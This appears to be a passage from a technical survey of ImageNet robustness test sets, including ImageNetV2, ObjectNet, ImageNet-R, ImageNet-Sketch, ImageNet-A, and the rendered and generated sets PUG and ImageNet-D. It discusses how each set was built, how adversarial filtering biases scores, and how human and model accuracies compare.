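If the new photographs are less obvious, people might do worse on them too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five of its authors, who learned to use the full list of 1,000 classes.

They first had to fix the scoring. Three of them went through the 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given for about 40,000 images and decided whether each was correct. Under their multi-label accuracy, an answer counts as right if it names anything in the picture that has an ImageNet class. For example, one photograph labelled "picket fence" shows a wedding party in front of the fence, and a classifier that answers "gown" now gets credit.

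All five then trained on other validation images, wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart and asked a dog-show judge about difficult breeds. For the test, they labelled 1,000 images from each set in a mixed order, and could consult the guide and 100 training images for each class. They had no fixed time limit and took a median of 26 seconds per image. Afterwards, they reviewed the human answers in the same way as the models' answers.

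| | Multi-label accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Multi-label accuracy on ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

Every person's two scores were within one point of each other, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. That includes FixRes, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. With 1,000 images per set, chance can move the difference between a person's two scores by about two points, so the people may have lost a little, but not as much as the models. Persons A, B and C had reviewed the test images months earlier and might have remembered some, but the scores of D and E, who had never seen them, changed just as little.

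People had the most trouble with animals. Nine of the ten images that all five people got wrong were of dogs. On the 590 classes of objects, person C scored 99.1% on ImageNet and 99.8% on ImageNetV2, while FixRes scored 95.0% and 89.1%.

These results are compatible with the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found. A worker's click measures whether someone notices the object while scanning a grid of 48 pictures for a few cents, whereas Shankar and colleagues measured whether a trained person can name it after a careful look. An object can be less obvious in a photograph that still contains everything needed to name it. The selection bias therefore explains why ImageNetV2 is harder than intended, and the human scores show that a good enough classifier need not lose accuracy on it.

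### Pictures with more than one right answer

Another explanation for the drop is that ImageNetV2 contains more pictures with several valid labels, so models lose more points there for correct answers. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that this is a primary cause. They scored 315 models by taking as many of a model's top guesses as the picture has valid labels, so a picture with three valid labels gets three guesses. They report that this scoring makes the gap between the two test sets much smaller.

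The share of images with two or more labels depends on who does the labelling. Anzaku and colleagues cite estimates from Shankar and colleagues of 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNetV2, based on 1,000 images from each. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), using its own labels, reports a share of nearly 48% for ImageNetV2 and finds that models consistently scored higher on images with only one label.

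Multiple labels probably explain part of the drop, but calling them the main cause seems too strong. Shankar and colleagues also accepted any valid label, and the models still lost 5 to 8 points with a single guess per image. The effects of multiple labels and selection bias can't simply be added, because the two may partly cover the same images. A cluttered picture is likely to get fewer clicks for any one of its objects, even though workers were instructed to ignore clutter.

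### ObjectNet

Recht and colleagues (2019) tried to collect the ImageNetV2 photographs in the same way as the original ImageNet ones. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed ObjectNet to avoid patterns common in web photographs, such as showing a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong.

ObjectNet paid crowd workers to take new photographs at home instead of searching for existing ones. Each worker chose an object they owned and received randomly chosen instructions for which room to put it in, how to turn it and what angle to photograph it from. For example, a worker might have to lay a frying pan upside down on a bed. Other workers checked that each photograph showed the right object and followed the instructions. About half of the roughly 96,000 submissions passed, which left 50,000 images in 313 classes.

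Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes match ImageNet's, so a standard ImageNet model can only be tested on those. All of ObjectNet's classes are household objects that people can pick up and turn around, so it has no dogs, lakes or lighthouses. It has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images. Each image has a red border one pixel wide to help detect copies in other datasets.

On the shared classes, models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, over three times the drop on ImageNetV2. Barbu and colleagues attributed this to the three controls. In some ways the photographs are easier than ImageNet's, because the object is usually near the middle and nothing hides it.

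Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction*, objected that many of the photographs show many other objects besides the labelled one. A classifier that answers "bed" for a frying pan lying on a bed is marked wrong, even though the bed is in the picture. He cropped the images of the shared classes to the labelled object and tested the models again. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on the full images, and 10 to 15 points higher than the figures published by Barbu and colleagues, whose full-image results were better than his. That leaves a drop of about 25 to 35 points, and Borji agreed that the models still do badly on ObjectNet.

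The remaining 25 to 35 points probably slightly understate the effect of the unusual rooms, rotations and angles. Cropping removes other objects, but it also makes the target larger, which would probably raise accuracy on ImageNet too. Anzaku and colleagues mention earlier work in which zooming in on the right part of a picture raised ImageNet accuracy considerably. A fairer test would crop the objects in both sets and compare the results.

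### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch instead replace photographs with other depictions of objects. The images in both come from web searches, but the classes were handled differently.

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues ran searches like "lighthouse cartoon" for many other styles, including origami, tattoos, embroidery and toys. Mechanical Turk workers checked the results using a version of the interface from ImageNetV2. Graduate students then checked the remaining images and removed those with a wrong label or more than one label. The final set has 30,000 images in 200 classes.

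ImageNet-R uses only 200 classes for several reasons. Strawberries appear in art far more often than radiators. Some classes, such as triceratops, were unsuitable because ImageNet's own pictures of them are already mostly models and drawings. Few annotators could tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Leaving out classes reduces label errors, but the remaining classes are the ones people like to draw. The number of images also differs between classes, so popular subjects count for more in the overall accuracy.

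ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes and 36.1% of ImageNet-R images, a drop of 56 points. Its accuracy on the 200 ImageNet classes is much higher than on all 1,000 because the 200 are easier to tell apart, so comparing ImageNet-R with the 1,000-class accuracy would make the drop look too small. Some ways of altering the training images reduce the drop.

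Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes for ImageNet-Sketch. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and took the first 100 for each class. They then manually deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies. The set has 50,889 images, or about 50 per class.

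Those copies are the most obvious fault. A model that fails on a sketch will often fail on its mirror image too, so the padded classes provide less evidence than their size suggests. The labels are also a concern, because some of ImageNet's dog breeds are hard to tell apart without colour, even in a good drawing. The search used only the class name, so for an ambiguous word like "crane" correct labels depend on the manual cleaning.

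AlexNet, which classifies more than half of ImageNet's photographs correctly, scored about 12% on the sketches. CLIP models later scored far higher on both sets.

### What a loss on drawings shows

The usual explanation for these large losses is that classifiers recognise objects by texture and colour more than by shape. A pencil drawing of a leopard keeps the outline but loses the yellow coat and most of the spots. Basart (2021), who helped make ImageNet-R, writes in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that the set "emphasizes shape over texture".

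*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence. The experiment used pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape, compared with about 96% of people's.

The drop on drawings fits this result but can't establish it alone, because a drawing changes several things at once. A sketch usually has a blank background, so it lacks the surroundings that help a model identify the object, as well as the texture. A cartoonist also changes the shape, by giving a dog a huge head or making it stand on two legs. In ImageNet-R the texture is often replaced rather than removed, so a knitted strawberry has the texture of wool. To measure how much of the loss is due to colour,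 one could test the same model on greyscale copies of the ordinary validation photographs, which differ from the originals only in colour.

Wang and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty for being able to guess the class from small patches of the image, which pushes it to use the overall shape. Its accuracy on the sketches rose from about 12% to about 13%, a gain of only one of the more than 40 points that AlexNet loses. Reliance on small patches could still be responsible for much more of the loss, since the penalty may not have removed that reliance.

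### Choosing between the designs

ObjectNet gives researchers the most control over possible causes of error. Room, rotation and angle vary at random, independently of the object, so a researcher can compare photographs that differ in one of them. ImageNetV2 was not designed to change anything, so it took a second study with new votes to find out what had changed. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch give an intermediate level of control, because their change of style is obvious but affects texture, colour, shape and background together.

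ImageNetV2 is the most realistic test of applying a classifier to another batch of ordinary web photographs. ObjectNet shows real objects in real homes, but often in unusual positions and places, such as a frying pan upside down on a bed. Its results are more relevant to a household robot, which has to recognise things wherever someone has left them, than to a program that sorts holiday pictures. The drawings in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch matter for software that handles general web images, but hardly at all for a camera in a factory.

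Search engines influenced which images went into every set except ObjectNet. If a search service ranks its results with an image classifier, the top results will be easy for classifiers, and a test set made from them will understate the loss of accuracy. Recht and colleagues avoided this in ImageNetV2 by sorting results by date. Wang and colleagues took the first 100 results from Google, so ImageNet-Sketch is more vulnerable to this problem, although the low scores on it suggest that the ranking didn't make the test easy.

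Sketches from a web search are the cheapest to collect, since they mainly take time to clean. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues paid workers ten cents per grid, so ten votes on each of the 208,145 candidates would have cost about $5,000 in wages. Engstrom and colleagues spent at least $8,000 to collect 40 votes per image on far fewer pictures. Anyone who repeats the procedure should plan for that second round, with new workers voting on the chosen images, because the bias can't be detected from the votes used to choose them. ObjectNet kept only about half of its staged photographs, and its method only works for things that people have at home.

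## ImageNet-A and the selection of images by a model's errors

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, like ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but its images were selected using a classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled pictures from the web and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified, a method called adversarial filtering. This makes a very hard test out of easily obtained pictures, but the scores depend on which model was used for the filtering.

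### How 81,413 dragonflies became 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first picked 200 ImageNet classes for which an error would be serious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out classes that had changed a lot since 2012, such as the iPod, and classes that tend to overlap, such as the pencil sharpener and the pencil case. They then selected images in four steps.

1. They downloaded pictures that users had already labelled, from sites including iNaturalist (for animals), Flickr and DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because in some classes no image would have survived the next step.
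2. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each picture. Both networks had trained on ImageNet. One had trained further on the 200 classes alone, and the other used only 200 of its 1,000 outputs. If any crop got the right answer, they deleted the picture. They also deleted it if either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence.
3. Some mistakes were very common, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes. They made a shortlist in which each confusion appears at most 15 times.
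4. Graduate students memorised the classes and picked clear pictures from the shortlist that showed only one of them. This took several months.

For the dragonfly class, the first step produced 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the two networks removed 89% of them, leaving 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452. The students chose 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs, though they could have chosen hundreds more.

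The finished set has 7,500 images. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of ImageNet's own photographs of these classes right. Their scores on ImageNet-A, all from 2021 or earlier, are far lower:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.15 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16 |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 |

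Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A images correctly. That figure is for their own graduate students, who had unusual practice with these classes, so other people might score lower.

The same team built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops. The team kept pictures that a ResNet-50 labeled confidently, and necessarily wrongly. ImageNet-O tests whether a model's confidence drops on unfamiliar objects, so its scores are not accuracies and do not belong on the scatter plot.

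### What the filter does to a score

Suppose, as an invented case, that two models each miss 240 of 1,000 images, and that 180 of those misses are the same.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 700 | 60 |
| First model wrong | 60 | 180 |

Both models are 76% accurate. If the test set keeps only the 240 images that the first model misses, the first model scores 0% by construction and the second scores 60/240, or 25%. Filtering with the second model instead would reverse the result, so the 25-point gap does not indicate which model is better.

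This effect is much smaller on ImageNet-A than in the example. The newly trained ResNet-50 has the same design as the filter networks but was not used for filtering, and it still scores only 2.17%. This is probably because the filter is strict. The ten crops and the 15% rule remove images that the filter networks came close to classifying correctly. A ResNet-50 is far from the right answer on the images that remain, so retraining it changes little.

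A filter of this kind also keeps mislabelled pictures. If a user has labelled a picture of a damselfly "dragonfly", a good classifier will not predict "dragonfly", and the picture will look like a hard example of a dragonfly. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly labels were wrong (an invented rate) and all of those pictures passed the filter, they would make up about 9% of the 8,925 that passed. The final selection by hand therefore matters more here than in a test set without a filter.

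The students seem to have caught most such cases. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, ten volunteers later checked all 7,500 images and removed 127, or 1.7%. Some of these showed objects from two classes, such as a pug with a basketball, and one labeled "ambulance" showed no ambulance.

### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

On most natural test sets, standard models fall close to a single line when their accuracy is plotted against their ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend when they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and they had to fit the line in two pieces, one on each side of ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on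 ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNetV2.

They conclude that adversarial filtering can create test sets that are hard only for the models that exist at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. Their examples "transfer" to models that played no part in the filtering, including vision transformers, whose design is quite unlike ResNet-50's, and they take this as evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses.

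The low scores of the older networks support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that different networks make related mistakes. If the mistakes were unrelated, DenseNet-121 would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right, as it does on ordinary pictures, but it gets 2%. AlexNet has a very different design and also fails on nearly all the same images.

But shared weaknesses would also produce the bend. Suppose the same images are hard for every model, so that a better model's errors are always among a worse model's errors. In a hypothetical example, a filter model misclassifies 80 of 1,000 images (92% accuracy), and other models are tested on those 80.

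| Accuracy on all 1,000 images (%) | Images missed | Accuracy on the 80 filtered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 120 | 0 |
| 92 (the filter model) | 80 | 0 |
| 93 | 70 | 12.5 |
| 95 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 97 | 30 | 62.5 |

Models no more accurate than the filter model score zero on the filtered set. Above that level, each additional point of ordinary accuracy adds 12.5 points on the filtered set, because ten images make up 1% of the full set and 12.5% of the filtered one. Real models don't share their mistakes this perfectly, and the candidate pictures for ImageNet-A did not come from ImageNet. Still, the example reproduces the flat and steep parts of the plot with no special robustness in newer models.

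So the networks up to ResNet-50's level do share weaknesses, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but their claim is weaker for better models. Basart, who co-wrote the ImageNet-A paper, uses a strict definition of transfer, under which a new model should not do significantly better than the model used to filter the images. By that definition, the images clearly don't transfer to DeiT-base, which scores 28.2%. They don't transfer to ResNet-152 either, because with 7,500 images, chance moves a score of 6% by only about half a point either way.

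Taori and colleagues slightly overstate their case if the comparison stops at DeiT-base, which still scores more than 60 points below its usual accuracy on ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with hundreds of millions of extra images, supports their case better. It had reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A by 2020, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples*, which also warns that models trained on web images may have seen pictures from the same sources.

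Large gains on ImageNet-A can also correspond to modest gains on ordinary photographs. Only 11% of the 81,413 downloaded dragonfly photographs remained after filtering with the two networks. If a new model recognised 28% of the remaining photographs, its accuracy on the full set would rise by only about three percentage points.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared ways to raise the score and found that new architectures helped more than new training methods. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 3.8%, and using CutMix instead, which pastes parts of training pictures into one another, raised it to 7.3%. A Res2Net-50, which changes the network's internal blocks, reached 14.59%. They concluded that changing the architecture is a promising way to improve robustness.

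That comparison is slightly uneven because all the training methods were tested on ResNet-50, the architecture whose errors were used to select the images. A different architecture does not by itself ensure a high score, as DenseNet-121's result shows, but a fairer test would apply the same training methods to a network unrelated to the one used for filtering. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, also helped, raising ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.41%.

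A ResNet-50 trained on 80% of ImageNet-A still got less than 2% of the remaining images right. This suggests that the images don't all share one simple fault, although 30 training pictures per class may be too few to learn from.

### SWAG and AFLite

Researchers had already seen a filtered test quickly become easy. The test, *SWAG* (2018), has 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday events. Each question gives the caption of a moment in a video and four candidates for the next caption, one real and three wrong ones selected by adversarial filtering.

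*HellaSwag* (2019), a follow-up, describes the procedure. In each round, a program randomly splits the questions into a training part and a test part and trains a model on the training part. It then uses the model to find wrong endings in the test part that are too easy to reject, and replaces them with harder machine-written ones. At the end, people remove any "wrong" ending that looks realistic.

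When *SWAG* came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later the language model BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues cite this as the same phenomenon as the bend in ImageNet-A.

The *SWAG* method needs a supply of spare wrong answers and a newly trained model in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that needs neither and takes less computation. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) set out its theory and tested it more widely.

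1. Train a network on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the network to turn every other item into a vector.
2. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the vectors in one part and let it predict the labels in the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove a batch of the most predictable items, provided that their scores reach a set threshold, and return to step 2. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

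In an invented example, if the classifiers predict an item's label correctly 45 times out of 50, its score is 0.9, which makes it a candidate for removal when the threshold is 0.75. AFLite is meant to remove items that a model can solve through accidental patterns in the dataset. It discards the easiest items and may keep moderately difficult ones, whereas ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a test in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy remained high. On ImageNet, the pictures AFLite kept were more varied than the ones it removed, and included a butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. Le Bras and colleagues argue that filtered datasets make better benchmarks.

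*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested that argument. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test items of four language datasets, repeated the filtering with 18 different models, and scored all 18 on every filtered test set. Filtering with a stronger model generally produced a harder test. Most models score between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a test of the same kind as SNLI, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%.

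The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Except for the weakest, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained network as the model, and none rose. Some of the other changes in rank are probably noise, because the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI left all the scores within about ten points of each other, where a few items could change a model's rank.

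Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and they also agreed less on the items that survived stronger filters. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of these items were difficult, how many were ambiguous and how many were mislabelled.

### Backgrounds and small objects

The bend shows that the images in ImageNet-A are hard for many models, but not why. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped their filter would remove pictures that a model can classify correctly with a shortcut, such as a familiar background. But the filter also favours pictures in which the same shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples* notes that the objects in ImageNet-A are often small and in cluttered or unusual surroundings, like a stingray on a shore.

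Its authors asked volunteers to draw a box around the object in each picture, and then tested the models on the boxed part alone.

| Model | Full image (%) | Cropped to the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 |

As with ObjectNet, cropping enlarges the object as well as removing the background. To separate the two effects, the paper tests ResNet-50 on crops that keep the object at roughly its original size, where its accuracy is 16.94%. The paper therefore attributes about 17 points of the gain mainly to removing the background and the other 8 mainly to enlarging the object.

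ResNet-50 is poorly suited to this calculation because the filter removed every image it classified correctly. Its score is therefore exactly 0%, and almost any change to the pictures would raise it. A newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17%, which roughly indicates how much a change with no real benefit can add. Cropping raised the score of ResNeXt-101, which was not used to filter the images, by 29 points, so most of the improvement is real.

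Even the best model in the table misclassifies 40% of the cropped objects, so backgrounds and object size explain only part of the difficulty. The authors then built ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 pictures with less background. They left out very small objects and filtered again with ResNet-50. The best classifier scored 49.57%, while two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. At least one of them correctly labelled 92% of the sample, so nearly all the pictures can be recognised, though not by everyone.

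### Choosing and reporting a filter

The filter model should be one that nobody intends to rank, and preferably not closely related to any model that will be ranked. It should also be less accurate than the models being compared. Models less accurate than the filter will all score near zero, as AlexNet and ResNet-18 do on ImageNet-A, so the test can't be used to rank them. But Phang and colleagues found that with a very strong filter, every model scores close to chance and the labels are more disputed.

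Using several filter models of different designs should spread the disadvantage more evenly. The two ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A don't do this because they share a design and a training set. Phang and colleagues suggested mixing designs but did not test it, and they noted that it would take more resources and would not solve the problem of disputed labels. Requiring every filter model to fail could make that problem worse, because all of them are likely to be marked wrong on a mislabeled image. It would be safer to make a separate test set with each filter model and check whether the evaluated models rank in the same order on each set.

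Researchers who publish a filtered test set should report the exact filter model, the number of crops, the confidence threshold and the number of images left after each step. Plots should mark the filter model's own score, and averages should exclude it, because it does not measure how difficult the images are. The human score should come from people who did not select the images.

The most useful addition would be a random sample of the unfiltered candidate images, with labels checked the same way. For the dragonflies, this could be 80 of the original 81,413 pictures. Comparing a model's accuracy on the two sets would show how much of its drop in accuracy comes from the filter and how much from the new source of pictures. The same check would work for generated images.

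## Rendered and generated test images

The people who photographed ObjectNet could place objects in unusual ways, such as a frying pan upside down on a bed, but they could use only things they owned. A program that makes images doesn't have this limit, so it can put a bench in a swimming pool and then change only the light. Once the program exists, each further picture takes very little work.

Earlier synthetic tests changed one aspect of existing photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by replacing the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut out objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds for ImageNet-9. In one version the new background comes from a random picture, and in another from a picture of the same class. Both versions have the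 same rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background, not of the cutting. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) computed corruptions from the geometry of the scene, which ImageNet-C's flat fog does not take into account.

### Rendering with a game engine

Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023), in *PUG*, built whole scenes with the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. Their test set PUG: ImageNet contains 724 3D models of objects from 151 ImageNet classes. By default, each object stands on an empty salt flat. The program then changes one factor at a time:

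- 64 backgrounds, including a Tokyo street and the ocean floor
- 18 camera angles and 18 rotations of the object
- six sizes, from half to 1.6 times the normal one
- nine textures, such as grass or plain red
- seven colours of light

This makes 122 images per object, or 88,328 in total. Covering every combination of these settings would have required more than five billion images. Without those combinations, the set can't show whether two changes together do more harm than each does alone.

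The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent. Swin and ViT-Base are both vision transformers.

| Model | ImageNet | Object turned left or right | Object rolled onto its side | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 45.1 | 25.6 | 39.7 | 31.1 | 14.1 | 32.8 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 38.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 26.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
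| CLIP-style ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

ViT-Base is slightly more accurate than Swin on ImageNet but much less accurate on every factor. Across their models, Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. The correlations range from −0.10 to 0.61, and the published p-values are consistent with a sample of nine models. With so few models, only a correlation above about 0.67 would be significant, so the test could miss a fairly strong relationship.

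The scores also reflect accuracy that a model loses because the images are renders. ResNet-101 falls from 82.3% on ImageNet to 39.7% on renders in which only the object's size varies. Size alone is unlikely to cause such a large drop. Much of it probably comes from features that all the renders share, such as the graphics, the bare setting and the 3D models, whose quality varies a lot. The light scores are even harder to interpret, because those renders show the object in an opera house instead of on the salt flat. ResNet-101's 14.1% therefore combines the effects of coloured light and a new setting.

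Bordes and colleagues checked indirectly for a gap between renders and photographs by looking for classes that ResNet-101 never got right, and found only three (submarine, shirt and loupe). They reason that if the network recognises a class at least once, its other failures on that class are probably due to the changed factors. But the locomotive passes this check with an accuracy of 0.31%, or one render in 320, which could be a lucky guess. It would be more useful to report each model's accuracy on the default renders, so readers could subtract the other scores from it, and to ask people to name the same objects.

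### Building ImageNet-D

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a written prompt. It needs no 3D models, so adding a class to a test takes little more than a new word in the prompt. The 2022 paper *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?* was an early attempt at such a test. It evaluated ten ImageNet models on 1,862 pictures in 17 categories, made with the generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Even the best model scored far below the best results on ImageNet.

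Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, worked on a much larger scale, with a generator called Stable Diffusion.

1. **Write prompts.** They took the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet and combined each with 468 backgrounds ("A backpack in the wheat field"), 47 textures ("A knitted backpack") and 32 materials ("A backpack made of leather"). That gives 61,811 combinations. The class named in the prompt becomes the image's label.
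2. **Test the whole pool.** A large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, got 95.8% of the background images right, 94.0% of the texture images and 93.8% of the material images. On ImageNet photographs it scored 74.6%, so the unfiltered pool was easy for it.
3. **Keep the failures.** They kept only images that four "surrogate" models all got wrong. Three were CLIP models (ViT-L/14, the same model at a higher resolution, and a ResNet-50 version), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. They had tried up to eight surrogates. Each addition made the test harder for other models, but after the fourth the effect was smaller.
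4. **Check by hand.** Graduate students reviewed the images first. Mechanical Turk workers then answered two yes-or-no questions about each picture: whether they could recognise the named object, and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. Hidden test questions weeded out careless workers. The remaining 679 workers reached 91% agreement on a sample of the images.

After filtering, ImageNet-D contains 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. A later training experiment used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. The original pool therefore probably held at least 116,000 images, of which ImageNet-D makes up about 4% or less.

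| Model | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 12.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 32.7 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 42.9 | 22.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 21.9 |

The ResNet and the ViTs lose between 55 and 60 points compared with ImageNet, and the two CLIP models lose 41 and 46.

### How much of the drop comes from the filter

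As with ImageNet-A, the filter puts models that resemble the filter models, here mainly CLIP models, at a disadvantage. The filter used no ordinary ViTs, yet they score lowest, so CLIP's lead of about ten points over them is probably too small. It isn't possible to tell by how much, because Zhang and colleagues give accuracies on the unfiltered pool only for CLIP. CLIP's low score is also easy to misread, because although its ViT-B/16 model misses 78% of ImageNet-D, those errors would lower its accuracy on the whole pool by only about three points.

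Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs. This table includes LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two models that answer written questions about images.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs (%) | Filtered ImageNet photographs (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

They present this as evidence that generated images are about as good as photographs at finding failures that carry over to new models. But the comparison also weakens the case that strange backgrounds and materials cause the failures, because ordinary photographs of ordinary scenes became even harder under the same filter. To measure the effect of a swimming pool behind the bench, one would have to compare images of benches with and without the pool before any filtering.

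DeepAugment, a training method that distorts images with neural networks, improved a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 81.7 to 70.3, but its accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. Three other methods also improved the mCE without helping on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't capture real robustness in their setting. But as with the training methods tested on ImageNet-A, every network in this comparison is a ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 helped to choose the images.

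Standard models may also do badly on ImageNet-D because they have never trained on generated images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on the 111,098 easy generated images, and its ImageNet-D accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. The same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, the generated images helped only slightly more than the extra ImageNet photographs, with accuracies of 26.1% and 24.8% respectively.

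### Two options against a full list

MiniGPT-4's 72.0% and ResNet-101's 12.6% are not directly comparable because the models were tested differently. ResNet-101 chose from the full list of classes, while MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA chose between the correct class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 had given the most confidence. Random guessing would score 50% with two options and under 1% with 113 classes.

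LLaVA's 49.7% is therefore no better than chance. On the material images it scored 36.3%, clearly below chance, probably because the wrong option is CLIP's own mistaken answer and LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, tends to make the same mistake.

A standard correction for guessing assumes that a model recognises a share k of the images and guesses among m options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/m, which gives

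k = (accuracy − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

For MiniGPT-4, k is (0.72 − 0.5)/0.5, or 44%. This figure still isn't comparable with ResNet-101's score, because MiniGPT-4 only had to rule out one class and the formula assumes that guesses are random. The drops in accuracy aren't comparable either, because MiniGPT-4 starts at 88.8% on ImageNet and would reach chance level after losing 39 points, while ResNet-101 lost 55 points.

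A simple remedy would be to give every model the same two options. For an ordinary classifier, this means comparing only its outputs for those two classes. CLIP ViT-L/14 would then score 0%, because the filter kept only images on which that model had scored the wrong option higher.

### When the prompt is the label

A generated image may not match its label, because the label is chosen before the image is made, whereas a person labels a photograph after looking at it.

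An ambiguous class name can make the generated images wrong for a whole class. ImageNet's papillon is a small dog, but the word is French for butterfly, and *Fake it till you make it* (2022) cites it as a class whose meaning Stable Diffusion gets wrong. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) clarified the prompts for 105 of the 1,000 classes. It also found that a prompt with several synonyms, such as ImageNet's full entry for the chameleon, can produce an image of several animals instead of one.

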